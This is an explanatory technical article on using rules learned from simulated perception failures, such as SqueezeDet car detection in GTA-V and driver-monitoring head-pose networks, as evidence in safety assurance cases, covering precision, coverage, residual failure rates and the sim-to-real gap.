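# Rules learned from simulated failures as evidence for certifying perception systems

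## What a failure-region rule says and what certification would need from it

A failure-region rule is a short, readable condition that describes when a perception system tends to go wrong. For a camera that watches the driver, the rule might be "head turned more than 60 degrees and lamp above 45 degrees". Engineers learn such rules by testing perception systems in simulators. A perception system is the sensors and software, usually a neural network, that turn images or other signals into a description of the surroundings. In an aircraft, it might pick out the runway during an approach. In an automated car, it finds lanes, traffic lights and other road users, and separate planning and control modules use its description to steer and brake. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats this arrangement as the common one. Perception errors matter because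 the planning module cannot brake for a pedestrian who is missing from its input.

Before a certification authority accepts a perception system, the maker has to argue that it is safe enough for a stated use, and real-world testing rarely supplies all the evidence. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres just to show with statistical confidence that it kills no more often than human drivers. A software change can mean collecting evidence again. Simulators produce rare and dangerous scenes on demand, many at a time, without hurting anyone.

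### From scene settings to an error rate

A simulator builds each scene from named settings, its simulator parameters: time of day, weather, distance, the angle of a head. Write θ for one choice of values. The simulator turns θ into an image, the network turns the image into an answer, and a scoring function compares the answer with the truth:

outcome = score(network(simulator(θ))), either pass or fail.

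In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) formalise the chain in this order and then look for the part of the parameter space where one outcome is most probable.

A good reason to work with θ instead of raw pixels is that nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and therefore nobody can state a requirement over that set. In a simulator, as Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS*, the number and positions of the pedestrians are inputs. Every image therefore comes with the correct answer, and engineers can test the requirement that "the network finds every pedestrian". The drawback is that this requirement defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws as one.

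The scorer also involves a choice about what counts as a failure. For a network that picks a category, failure means the wrong category. For one that outputs a number, such as a gaze angle, *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure when the error exceeds a threshold that a domain expert sets. Every error rate calculated afterwards depends on that threshold.

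The simulated error rate, e_sim(θ), is the share of images on which the network fails when many are generated at the same settings θ. Usually θ fixes only a few settings, and e_sim(θ) averages over the details that vary from image to image, such as whose face is shown and what is in the background. If θ fixed every detail of the scene, a deterministic simulator and network would give a rate of exactly 0 or 1.

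Rendering an image and running the network on it takes time, so engineers fit a faster surrogate model, ê(θ), to the results they have and use it to predict the error rate at settings they never simulated. The surrogate can be a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A failure-region rule is a surrogate simple enough to read. Some rules are derived from another surrogate. For one of their methods, Kim and colleagues fit a random forest to the simulator results and then extract rules from the forest. The extraction step can then guarantee a rule's precision only against the forest's predictions. Measuring its precision against the network requires rendering new images inside the region the rule describes and counting the network's errors.

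### Reading a rule off a table

An invented example shows the procedure. A camera watches the driver, and a network estimates which way the head points. Engineers vary two parameters, head angle and lamp height, and render 1,000 images for each of the four combinations. The network fails at these rates:

| | Lamp at 45° or below | Lamp above 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned 60° or less | 1% | 3% |
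| Head turned more than 60° | 6% | 80% |

A turned head or a high lamp does little harm alone, but together they hide the eyes in shadow. The obvious rule is "if the head turns more than 60 degrees and the lamp is above 45 degrees, expect failure".

Precision and coverage describe how good the rule is. Precision is the share of cases inside the rule that have the predicted outcome, here 80%. Coverage is the share of all cases that fall inside it, here 25%. The residual failure rate matters more for safety. It is the network's failure rate after excluding the region, here 100 of 3,000 images, or 3.3%.

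A cruder rule, "head turned more than 60 degrees", covers half the images with a precision of only 43%. It is a worse diagnosis because it includes a set of scenes in which the network succeeds 94% of the time, but it leaves a residual failure rate of only 2% outside the rule. Rule learners do not normally optimize for a low residual failure rate. The widely used method in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision meets a set threshold, without considering the failure rate outside the rule.

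Ribeiro and colleagues define both quantities relative to a sampling distribution D, the recipe by which test cases come about. For a rule A that predicts failure,

precision(A) = P_D(failure | A holds), coverage(A) = P_D(A holds).

Both numbers change when D changes, even if the network stays the same. Kim and colleagues sample scene features uniformly from their ranges unless the scenario description specifies otherwise. Uniform sampling is a sensible way to explore, but it doesn't represent real traffic well.

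### How often each condition occurs

Calculating an overall failure probability therefore also requires the operational distribution p(θ), which is how often each combination of conditions occurs in real service. The overall probability is the sum of p(θ) × e(θ) over all conditions. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) define the equivalent quantity for classifiers as an integral over inputs and call it the probability of misclassification per random input.

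Suppose that drivers of the invented car face roughly forward under a low lamp 90% of the time and forward under a high lamp 6% of the time. They turn far round under a low lamp 3.5% of the time, and under a high lamp 0.5%. The overall failure probability is then

0.90 × 1% + 0.06 × 3% + 0.035 × 6% + 0.005 × 80% ≈ 1.7%.

The overall failure rate was 22.5% on the evenly spread test images, but the same error rates imply 1.7% in service. The corner of the table that the rule identifies contains 89% of the failures in the simulated test set but about 24% of those implied for service. Excluding that corner would therefore reduce the overall service failure rate only from 1.7% to 1.3%.

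The result also depends on p(θ). If the bad corner makes up 2% of driving instead of 0.5%, at the expense of the most benign cell, the overall rate rises to 2.9%. No simulator can supply the corner's true share of driving. It has to come from records of real use or, as Fahmy and colleagues propose for estimating exposure to a hazard, from domain knowledge.

### The two gaps

So far every error rate has been a simulated one. Let e_real(θ) be the share of real camera images, taken in the conditions that θ describes, on which the same network fails. An authority cares about e_real. The rule offers ê. Since the difference between them is (e_sim − ê) + (e_real − e_sim), the triangle inequality gives, at every θ,

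|e_real − ê| ≤ |e_sim − ê| + |e_real − e_sim|.

The first term on the right is the surrogate gap, between the rule and the simulator, and the second is the sim-to-real gap, between the simulator and the world. More simulator runs and a better fit shrink the surrogate gap, and statistical methods can bound it from a finite number of runs. More simulation does not shrink the sim-to-real gap; doing that requires real sensor data from matching conditions.

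In the cell with a turned head and a low lamp, the simulated error rate is 6%. The rule, read as a surrogate with one figure for everything outside the corner, gives 3.3%, so the surrogate gap is 2.7 percentage points. If real cameras fail 10% of the time in this cell, the sim-to-real gap is 4 points and the rule is off by 6.7. If they fail 3% of the time, the two errors nearly cancel and the rule is off by only 0.3. A spot check with real images from this cell would then make the rule look excellent, but only because the errors happened to cancel, which they may not do in the next cell.

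The direction of the gap between simulation and reality matters as much as its size. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where the simulator is easier than reality and hides failures, from false alarms, where it produces failures that real tests do not reproduce. False alarms, which include spurious failures caused by invalid or unrealistic simulated images, mostly waste effort. False confidence is dangerous, so a safety argument can drop the absolute values and use only upper limits: e_real is at most ê, plus the most by which the simulator's value could exceed the surrogate's, plus the most by which the real value could exceed the simulator's.

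Existing certificates for simulated evidence work in much this way. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), a typical method quantifies the discrepancy between the simulated and real distributions and then corrects the simulated bound for it, so a cautious estimate directly loosens the final guarantee. Some methods estimate the correction from paired trials, in which the same scene is staged once in the simulator and once in reality. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that matching outputs do not prove that the network relied on the same parts of the image in both trials. If it relied on different parts, there is less reason to expect the outputs to match in settings that the paired trials did not cover.

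### Claims, arguments and evidence

All this has to go into a document called the assurance case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as a convincing argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do its intended job in one stated application and environment. The argument starts from a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims by explicit reasoning, until each of the smallest claims rests on evidence such as a test report.

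For the invented camera, the top claim might be that the car handles the driver's head pose safely because it never relies on the network where the network fails more than 2% of the time overall. This rests on two subclaims. The first is that the car ignores the network inside the rule's corner, supported by a test of whatever detects the corner. The second is that the network fails on fewer than 2% of images in service outside the corner, supported by the table, which gives 1.3% when weighted by p(θ).

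The weak point in the case is that its claim about the remaining conditions concerns real cameras, while its evidence concerns rendered images. Dong and colleagues list "substitution" among the standard argument steps, in which a claim about one object becomes a claim about an equivalent object. Their notation makes an assumption that needs justification a separate side-claim. Replacing the real camera with the simulated one is a substitution, and the sim-to-real gap puts the assumed equivalence in doubt. Reviewers call a reason to doubt part of an assurance case a defeater, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one example. SCSC also states that using its notation does not establish that the argument is true.

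### Repair, exclusion, and a claim about the rest

How much of this a rule has to withstand depends on what engineers use it for. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) divides safety validation into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It takes this division from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). A rule can be good enough for finding failures but nearly useless for estimating their probability.

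Repairing the network is the least demanding use of a failure-region rule. Engineers read the rule, generate more images that satisfy it, retrain the network on them and test again, as Fahmy and colleagues do. Precision helps, since a vague rule wastes images, but coverage and the operational distribution hardly matter, and a spurious failure only adds some work. Retraining produces a different network with different error rates everywhere, so a rule learned before the repair is not evidence about the network that ships.

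Excluding conditions has stricter requirements. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is approved or intended to operate; the standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. If a manufacturer removes the rule's region from this domain, the region's boundary must be correct for the real camera. If real failures begin at 50 degrees of head turn and the simulator puts the boundary at 60, the domain still includes ten degrees in which the system fails. The car must also be able to tell, while driving, that it has entered the region. It can compute the sun's height from the time and its position, but a street lamp's angle is much harder to determine. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses this requirement by using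 its learned rules as a run-time monitor.

In aviation, a restriction on image conditions must also agree with limits on the aircraft, because the scheme in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives each layer of the design, down to the machine-learning subsystem, its own operational design domain. The boundary of such a restriction is hard to draw because, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

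The most demanding use of failure rules is to claim that the conditions outside them are safe. The rules do not directly support this claim, because "If the head turns far and the lamp is high, the network fails" does not imply "otherwise the network succeeds". Ribeiro and colleagues state that their rules are sufficient conditions, that a user lacks the information to predict the model where a rule does not apply, and that a set of such rules is "not exhaustive". SCSC's sample argument, which shows safety by eliminating all hazards, depends on an explicit assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. The corresponding assumption here is that the rules cover every failure region that matters.

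It can be false in several ways. A region can be so small that the test misses it. If the network always fails in one thousandth of the sampled conditions, 3,000 random images have about a one in twenty chance of including none of those conditions. A failure can also depend on something that no parameter sets directly. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes a shadow that changes how the nose looks to the network. The shadow depends on light direction, light intensity and head orientation together, so simple thresholds on each will fit the failure badly. Finally, the simulator may not model the cause, such as a scratched lens, in which case e_sim does not include the resulting error, and all of it is part of the sim-to-real gap.

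So the claim needs evidence from conditions outside those the rule describes. Dong and colleagues separate debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates reliability. A campaign that concentrated its images on the failure region has done mostly debug testing. Engineers can also learn rules that predict success, as Kim and colleagues do. In the invented example, "head turned 60 degrees or less, or lamp at 45 degrees or below" predicts success with a precision of 96.7% and a coverage of 75%, so the residual failure rate under that rule is 3.3%. To use the claim in an assurance case, engineers have to measure that rate again with images from the real camera, weighting conditions by how often they occur in service.

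## Rules for a car detector tested in a game engine

Kim and colleagues learned failure rules for SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in camera images. They used the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA-V) as their simulator, which supplies each image with the true box around every car. SqueezeDet is old, but the study reports enough numbers to calculate how much its rules would support an assurance case.

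### Scenes written as programs

Kim and colleagues specified the scenes for the simulator to render in Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues introduced in *Scenic* (2018). A Scenic program describes a family of scenes. It gives features ranges or probability distributions, defaults fill in the rest, and each run draws one scene at random. "Require" statements reject any draw that breaks a condition. Without such constraints, according to Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *Scenic*, a dozen randomly placed cars would face sideways or intersect each other. The same kind of program can search recorded data for matching scenes, as in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021).

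In the first scenario, a car juts out over a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. The program fixes the camera car at one spot on the game's map and picks a random time between 6:00 and 18:00. It places the other car at a random visible point on the island, turned up to 90 degrees either way from the camera car's heading. That car must be fully in view, to the right, and 5 to 20 metres away. The program doesn't specify the weather or the car's model and colour, so Scenic picks uniformly at random from 14 kinds of weather, 14 models and the full range of colours.

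In scenario 2, one car partly hides another at a T-junction. In scenario 3, three cars merge into the camera car's lane at a place where the sun rises straight ahead. Scenario 4 has four cars. The nearest cuts in abruptly while another strays over the centre line.

### When an image counts as correct

SqueezeDet draws a box around each car it finds. A box is right if the area it shares with a true box is more than half the area that the two cover together. With TP right boxes, FP false ones and FN missed cars, the image's F1 score is

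F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

and the image counts as correct if F1 exceeds 0.8.

The test for a correct image is stricter when fewer cars are in view. With one car, as in scenario 1, a miss scores 0, and a false box next to a right one scores 0.67, so any mistake fails the image. With four cars, finding three scores 6/7, or 0.86, which passes. In scenario 4, SqueezeDet could miss the car cutting in and the image would still count as correct. The failure rates of 34.7% in scenario 1 and 10.4% in scenario 4 are therefore not comparable, and a safety argument would need a criterion tied to the cars the planner has to brake for.

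### Trees and anchors

For each scenario, Kim and colleagues rendered 950 images to learn rules from and another 950 to test them on. Each image became a row in a table, with the scene's settings, a few derived quantities such as the distance between two cars, and the label "correct" or "incorrect".

A decision tree splits such a table in two with a yes-or-no question about one feature. It picks the question that best separates the correct rows from the incorrect ones, then splits each part again. The answers along one path through the tree form a rule. The first split uses every row, so trees tend to find broad patterns.

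An anchor is a rule built from a single scene. The method looks for a few conditions that the scene satisfies and that keep the model's prediction nearly always the same when other features change. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the search, states that the rule must cover the starting scene and, with high probability, meet the precision threshold. The method estimates precision by sampling because precision can't be calculated exactly for an arbitrary model, according to *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes a forerunner of the method.

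Finding an anchor takes many samples, and rendering each one in the game would be very slow, so Kim and colleagues computed anchors on their random forest, for up to 50 training scenes per label. They kept the candidate rule with the highest precision on held-out scenes and used coverage only to break ties.

They also ran both methods in a "white-box" variant. A decision tree first finds patterns of active neurons in one layer of SqueezeDet that go with images it handles correctly or incorrectly. The rule learner then predicts, for example, "correct, with this pattern" instead of just "correct", on the theory that such images have more in common. This helped with the rules for success but mostly not with those for failure, where even the best pattern applied to fewer than 28% of the images.

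### The best rules

To check the failure rules, Kim and colleagues added each one to its Scenic program as a constraint and rendered 500 new images. The table shows the most precise rule of each kind. The success figures come from the 950 test images, and the failure figures come from the 500 new ones.

| Scenario | Rule for success | Correct images, all scenes → inside rule | Rule for failure | Failed images, all scenes → inside rule |
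|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other car at least about 11 m away | 65.3% → 89.4% | Other car is a "Pranger", at most 8.84 m away, with map x coordinate at most −200.76 | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| 2 | After 7:30, weather not "neutral", first car at least 11.3 m away and one of eight models | 72.3% → 82.3% | After 7:30, weather not "neutral", first car less than 11.3 m away | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| 3 | First car's red value at least 74.5 and heading at least 220.3° | 61.7% → 79.4% | Before 8:00, weather "neutral", first car's heading at most 218°, third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% → 83.4% |
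| 4 | First car one of eight models | 89.6% → 96.2% | Three named car models, two of them in set colour ranges | 10.4% → 57.3% |

Some of these rules are good diagnoses. The rule for scenario 1 shows that SqueezeDet does worse when a car is close than when it is further away, which few people would have guessed. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a similar failure at short distance for pedestrians in a simulator. Its experiments varied distance and crossing direction, with 15 runs per configuration. Background clutter may have caused the failure for adult pedestrians. In scenario 3, the condition "before 8:00" fits the low sun that the scenario was designed around.

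Other conditions are less credible. In scenario 2, the success and failure rules share the same time and weather conditions, so they differ only in the car models and the distance of 11.3 metres. Scenario 1's success rule was originally "x coordinate at least −198.1", a position on the game's map. It means "at least 11 metres away" only because the camera car never moves. Precise-looking limits such as 8.84 metres are also somewhat suspect, because Anchors first divides continuous features into bins, and the Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations.

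Still, there is decent evidence that SqueezeDet fails far more often inside three of the four failure rules than in the scenario as a whole. With 500 images, the 87.2% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. This higher failure rate is most of what matters to someone who wants more training images of the kind the network gets wrong. Fremont and colleagues had already shown that changing the training images can help. Their car detector did badly when one car overlapped another in the image, so they raised the share of overlapping cars in its training set without making the set larger. The detector then did much better on such images without losing accuracy on the original ones.

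### The failures a rule leaves behind

On the 950 test images, the failure rules had very low recall (the share of all failures that a rule catches), in some cases zero. This result matters most for assurance, but it takes up only one sentence in the paper. The 500 new images all satisfy the rule, so they can be used to measure its precision but not its recall.

The effect on safety can be worked out. Let r be the failure rate over all scenes, π the precision of a failure rule, c its coverage and ρ the residual failure rate. Failures inside the rule make up πc of all scenes, and failures outside it make up ρ(1 − c). Together they must equal r:

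r = πc + ρ(1 − c), so ρ = (r − πc) / (1 − c).

For the invented driver camera, r = 22.5%, π = 80% and c = 25%, and the formula gives 3.3%, the same result as counting.

For scenario 1, r is 0.347 and π is 0.872. If the rule covers 5% of scenes, the residual failure rate is

(0.347 − 0.872 × 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.32.

Excluding the scenes the rule covers lowers the failure rate from about 35% to 32%. Better precision would hardly help, since a rule that covered the same number of scenes, all of them failures, would still leave a rate of 31%. To get the remaining failure rate down to 10% at the same precision, the rule would have to cover 32% of scenes.

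The rule names one of 14 car models, and Scenic draws the models uniformly, so the rule covers at most about 7% of scenes. That share could be slightly higher if the program discards long vehicles more often because they do not fit in view. At 7%, the residual failure rate is at least 31%, and the rule catches at most 18% of the failures.

The same reasoning gives worse results for scenarios 3 and 4. In scenario 3, one scene in six falls before 8:00, one in 14 has neutral weather, and 37% have a low enough red value. Together these conditions select 0.44% of scenes, and the heading condition narrows that further. Excluding even the full 0.44% only lowers the failure rate from 38.3% to 38.1%. In scenario 4, the conditions on three car models and three colour ranges together select about one scene in 180,000. A random sample of 950 test images would almost certainly contain none of these, so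 a recall of zero is expected. An anchor always covers the scene it started from, and this one probably covers little more than a single training image and scenes very similar to it.

Scenario 2's rule has the lowest precision, with the detector failing in only 44.9% of the scenes that match it, but it might be the more useful rule to exclude. Its coverage depends on how often the program places the first car closer than 11.3 metres. If the rule covers a fifth of scenes, excluding them would lower the failure rate from 27.7% to 23.4%. That is roughly the largest drop that scenario 1's rule could achieve with nearly twice the precision.

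All this follows from how Kim and colleagues chose their rules. They wanted the most precise description of a failure, and high precision is easiest to find in small regions. That was reasonable for debugging, but for exclusion they should have chosen the rule with the lowest ρ.

### Staying inside the good region

The alternative is to rely on SqueezeDet only where a success rule holds. In scenario 1, the rule is that the other car is at least 11 metres away. The detector still fails on 10.6% of the images that satisfy this rule.

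The rule's F1 score, which combines its precision and recall, is only 0.52. If that score refers to the same labels as the precision, the rule includes about 37% of the images that SqueezeDet gets right and covers about 27% of the scenes. A system that used SqueezeDet's output only where the rule applies would then ignore it in nearly three quarters of the scenes, even though the output is correct in more than half of those. An ordinary decision tree produced a broader rule that covers about half the scenes, but the detector fails in 16% of them.

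Even the 10.6% may be optimistic. It would rest on roughly 250 test images, so it is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues also selected the rule for its high precision on held-out scenes, and if those were the same 950 images, part of that precision is luck. The figure is also a rate per image, but a moving car captures many images of the same obstacle. Separate still images cannot show whether SqueezeDet would miss that obstacle in one frame or for two seconds.

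A more basic difficulty with using these rules to restrict operation is that a manufacturer can limit driving to certain hours or weather, but cannot keep other people's cars 11 metres away or ban one model of car from the road. SqueezeDet also cannot signal that the vehicle has entered the bad region of scenario 1, because it cannot report the distance to a car it has failed to detect. A radar or another independent sensor would have to do that, and the safety argument would then rest largely on that sensor.

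### What the game left out

Unrequested pedestrians probably explain the weak result in scenario 2. GTA-V placed them close to the camera, although the Scenic program did not include any, and SqueezeDet often misclassified them as cars. In an image with two cars, one such false box lowers F1 to exactly 0.8 even if both cars are detected correctly, and the image fails because F1 must exceed 0.8. The game gives users no way to remove these pedestrians or record their positions. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors, which found the most precise failure rules in the other three scenarios, did no better than decision trees here.

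A detector could well mistake a pedestrian for a car on a real street, so these failures are not obviously spurious. But no rule could describe them, because the table of settings had no column for pedestrians. Since θ did not include pedestrians, the simulated error rate e_sim(θ) averaged over them. A reader of the finished rule would see a failure rate of 44.9% and some conditions on time, weather and distance, but could not tell from it that the main cause might be missing.

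Kim and colleagues planned to move to a simulator with deterministic control, such as CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer version of Scenic that replaces the earlier boxes with precise 3D shapes. This version also uses ray tracing to work out which objects hide others, which is directly relevant to a scenario about one car hiding another. The generator in *ScenicRules* (2026) builds Scenic programs from a list of manoeuvres and spatial relations, so people no longer have to write every program by hand.

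Better simulators would not establish how often these scenes occur on real roads. All four programs used only uniform distributions, with the camera fixed at one place and heading. A Pranger appears in one scene in 14 because the game has 14 car models to choose from. The base rates, such as 34.7%, and all the residual rates calculated from them therefore apply only to these artificial mixtures of scenes.

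The study also used no real images. Kim and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from GTA-V and tested it on other images from the game. Fremont and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained only on the game's images did well on real ones, so the game is at least somewhat realistic. But that work measured average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a detector would have the same weakness at 8.84 metres on images from a real camera. Kim and colleagues offer no evidence on whether any of their rules hold for real images.

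### Newer detectors and real photographs

Rule learners have since been applied to real photographs, which come without settings. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, address this by using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to label each pedestrian by attributes such as age, gender and clothing colour. An algorithm called SliceLine then searches combinations of up to two attributes and ranks them by both error rate and the number of pedestrians they cover.

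Ranking groups by size as well as miss rate makes a large difference. On BDD100k, a large set of real driving images, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN missed about 5.7% of pedestrians overall. The worst of the top five groups contained 14.2% of pedestrians, and the detector missed 22.1% of them. This group accounts for more than half of all the misses, and the formula gives a residual rate of 3.0% for the remaining pedestrians. The largest of the five groups has a lower miss rate, 12.6%, but it contains 34.4% of pedestrians, and the residual rate outside it is only 2.1%. In Scenario 1, the failure rule caught at most 18% of failures.

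These figures depend on how accurately CLIP labels people. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 samples per attribute by hand and used the results to correct the error rates, but the correction is approximate. They also tested the method on a network that recognises people in portraits, where the true labels were available. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, the uncorrected estimate was 38% and the corrected estimate was 61%. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%. In the driving study, they also left out pedestrians who appear small in the image and did not examine false detections.

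Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour are the attributes that recur in the worst groups for both Faster R-CNN and a second network. No operational design domain can exclude people by their skin or clothes, so these rules are good for showing that a network needs repair and for repairing it. *GH-ESD* (2025) objects to the whole approach because searching over tags assumes that failures break down into independent tags. Some failures do not, such as the shadow across a driver's nose, which depends on several settings at once.

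Distance can also be awkward to define in real recordings, whereas in a simulator it is known for every car. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of car detection with lidar (a laser scanner), uses the distance to the detector's own box, because a false detection has no real car to measure.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They took labelled real road images and added fog, darkness and rain by computer, each at nine strengths, for a total of 729 combinations. They then tested at which combinations three detectors (YOLO11s, RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN) reach an F1 score of 0.65, pooled over all the images. The result is a boundary surface rather than a rule written as a sentence, but it is still easy to inspect because it has only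 three familiar settings.

They fitted a Gaussian process to the results so far and at each step tested the combination expected to remove the most doubt about which others pass, whereas Kim and colleagues sampled at random. The method stopped after 69 tests on average. The researchers had also run all 729 combinations, so they could count both kinds of mistake. In 188 of 190 runs, the method misclassified at most 5% of the failing combinations as passing and at most 5% of the passing ones as failing. At combinations between the grid points, it made 23 wrong predictions out of 9,120, compared with 132 for random sampling with the same number of tests.

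The main advance on the 2019 study is that Li and colleagues measured how many failing conditions their boundary misses, which a rule's precision does not measure. Small failure regions remain a problem. In the two runs that did not meet the target, Faster R-CNN failed at only six or thirteen combinations, and the method missed one of them.

Li and colleagues also found that the boundaries between passing and failing conditions transfer poorly from one detector to another. When they used one detector's boundary to predict another's passes and failures, the error rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. YOLO11s had the best score in clear conditions, but it was the only one of the three detectors to fall short in half-strength fog and full darkness. A rule about SqueezeDet is therefore weak evidence about how a current detector will behave. Boundaries also transferred poorly between scenes. For a new image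 from a drive they had already measured, the predicted boundary misclassified 22% of the failing conditions as passes, and four extra tests on that image reduced this to 16%.

The standard for "passing" is also modest. At an F1 score of 0.65, the detector makes slightly more errors, counting both misses and false boxes, than correct detections. The weather is artificial, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their boundaries hold for natural fog and rain on a new route. The sim-to-real gap therefore remains, though it now applies only to the weather instead of the whole scene.

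## From real failures to simulator parameters in a driver-monitoring system

Kim and colleagues learned rules from simulated failures and used no real images. Fahmy and colleagues started with real photographs that a deep neural network (DNN) had got wrong. They searched a simulator for images on which the network failed in a similar way, then learned rules over the simulator parameters. They call the method SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs). The rules should help engineers identify what the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions.

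### Three networks and two simulators

IEE Sensing, a Luxembourg company that develops in-car sensors, provided the case studies and both simulators. IEE-Faces takes 20 seconds to render an image and has 13 parameters, which set the camera, the lamp's position, the head's three angles and the face model. IEE-Humans renders more detailed images, but takes 100 seconds for each. Its 23 parameters include lamp colour, age and freckles.

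Two of the networks sort pictures of heads into nine poses, such as "turned left" or "looking up". Fahmy and colleagues trained one, the Faces pose network, on images from IEE-Faces and the other, the Humans pose network, on images from IEE-Humans. The third network, also trained on IEE-Faces images, locates 27 landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. It fails on an image if its average error is 4 pixels or more.

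After the simulated training, Fahmy and colleagues trained all three networks further on a mix of simulated and real images, then tested them on real ones. The real head poses came from BIWI, a public collection of over 15,000 pictures of 20 people turning their heads in front of a Kinect motion sensor. Only two of these people sat close enough to the camera to resemble a driver filmed from the dashboard. The team used pictures of one for training and 500 pictures of the other for testing. IEE supplied its own photographs for the landmark network, including 1,000 for testing.

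With nine pose classes, a head one degree past a class boundary produces a failure if the network picks the neighbouring class. Such failures may be common. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, from the same research group, tested a similar pose network, and 431 of the network's 865 failing simulated images lay near a single boundary, at 10 degrees to one side. A rule learned from such failures may mostly describe where the labels change, which matters little for safety.

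### Grouping the failures

SEDE first groups the failing photographs with an earlier method called HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs). For each photograph, HUDD traces the network's wrong answer backwards through its layers and scores how much each neuron contributed. The scores for one layer form a heatmap. HUDD merges photographs with similar heatmaps into clusters. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

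This produced 31 clusters: ten for the Faces pose network, eleven for the Humans pose network and ten for the landmark network. Judging by the networks' test scores, each pose network failed on roughly 240 photographs and the landmark network on roughly 200, so an average cluster contains 20 to 25.

The method assumes that failures with similar heatmaps have the same cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), which introduced HUDD, offers some support for this. It found that simulated images in the same cluster had similar values for some simulator parameters. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, a later paper from the same group, was less favourable. It added known causes of failure to images, such as a face mask or blur, and compared 99 ways of clustering them. Methods based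 on heatmaps or autoencoders (networks that compress images) typically produced clusters in which about 65% of the images shared a cause, compared with 80% for methods that used features from a general-purpose image network.

Heatmaps did poorly when the cause affected the whole picture, as noise, blur and darkness do. Two blurred faces can end up in different clusters if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other has a shadow on the eyes. The combination the group recommends reached 94% and found every common cause, but only 85% of the rarer ones. SEDE does not use that combination, so some of its rules may describe a mixture of causes.

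### Searching the simulator

A cluster of photographs comes without simulator settings, so SEDE has to search for settings that produce similar failures. It measures how far a simulated image i is from a cluster C by

d(i, C) = (heatmap distance from i to the centre of C) / (radius of C).

The centre is the most typical photograph in the cluster, and the radius is the distance from the centre to the furthest member. A simulated image belongs to the cluster if d is at most 1.

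An evolutionary algorithm called PaiR (Pairwise Replacement) keeps 25 sets of parameter values and repeatedly recombines and alters them. It tries to minimise

F(i) = similarity of i to its nearest neighbour among the 25, if d(i, C) ≤ 1; otherwise F(i) = d(i, C).

Since the similarity is never above 1, any image inside the cluster scores better than any image outside it. The search therefore enters the cluster first and then spreads out within it. If it didn't spread out, all 25 images might show people with blue eyes, and the rule learner could wrongly identify eye colour as a cause.

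For each of PaiR's images, another search looks for a close image in the cluster that the network gets wrong. A further search then looks for an image that is close to each failing one but that the network gets right. Together, the two searches provide examples on both sides of the boundary between failure and success.

These searches are slow. With IEE-Faces, PaiR takes 40 hours per cluster and the other two searches take 20 hours each. With IEE-Humans, the times are 200, 100 and 100 hours. Running all the searches one after another for 31 clusters would take up to 6,000 hours, although searches for different clusters can run in parallel. A shorter search might be enough for a first look, because PaiR needed at most 25 hours to find an image in every cluster it eventually reached.

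### Reading a rule

The rule learner, PART, builds part of a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and starts again. The result is an ordered list, in which each line applies only if none of the lines above it did. Fahmy and colleagues give this example:

1. Head turned more than 50.34° to the person's left: failure.
2. Head turned less than 13.34° to the left, or to the right: correct.
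3. Head tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30°: failure.
4. Head tilted 60° or less: correct.
5. Anything else: failure.

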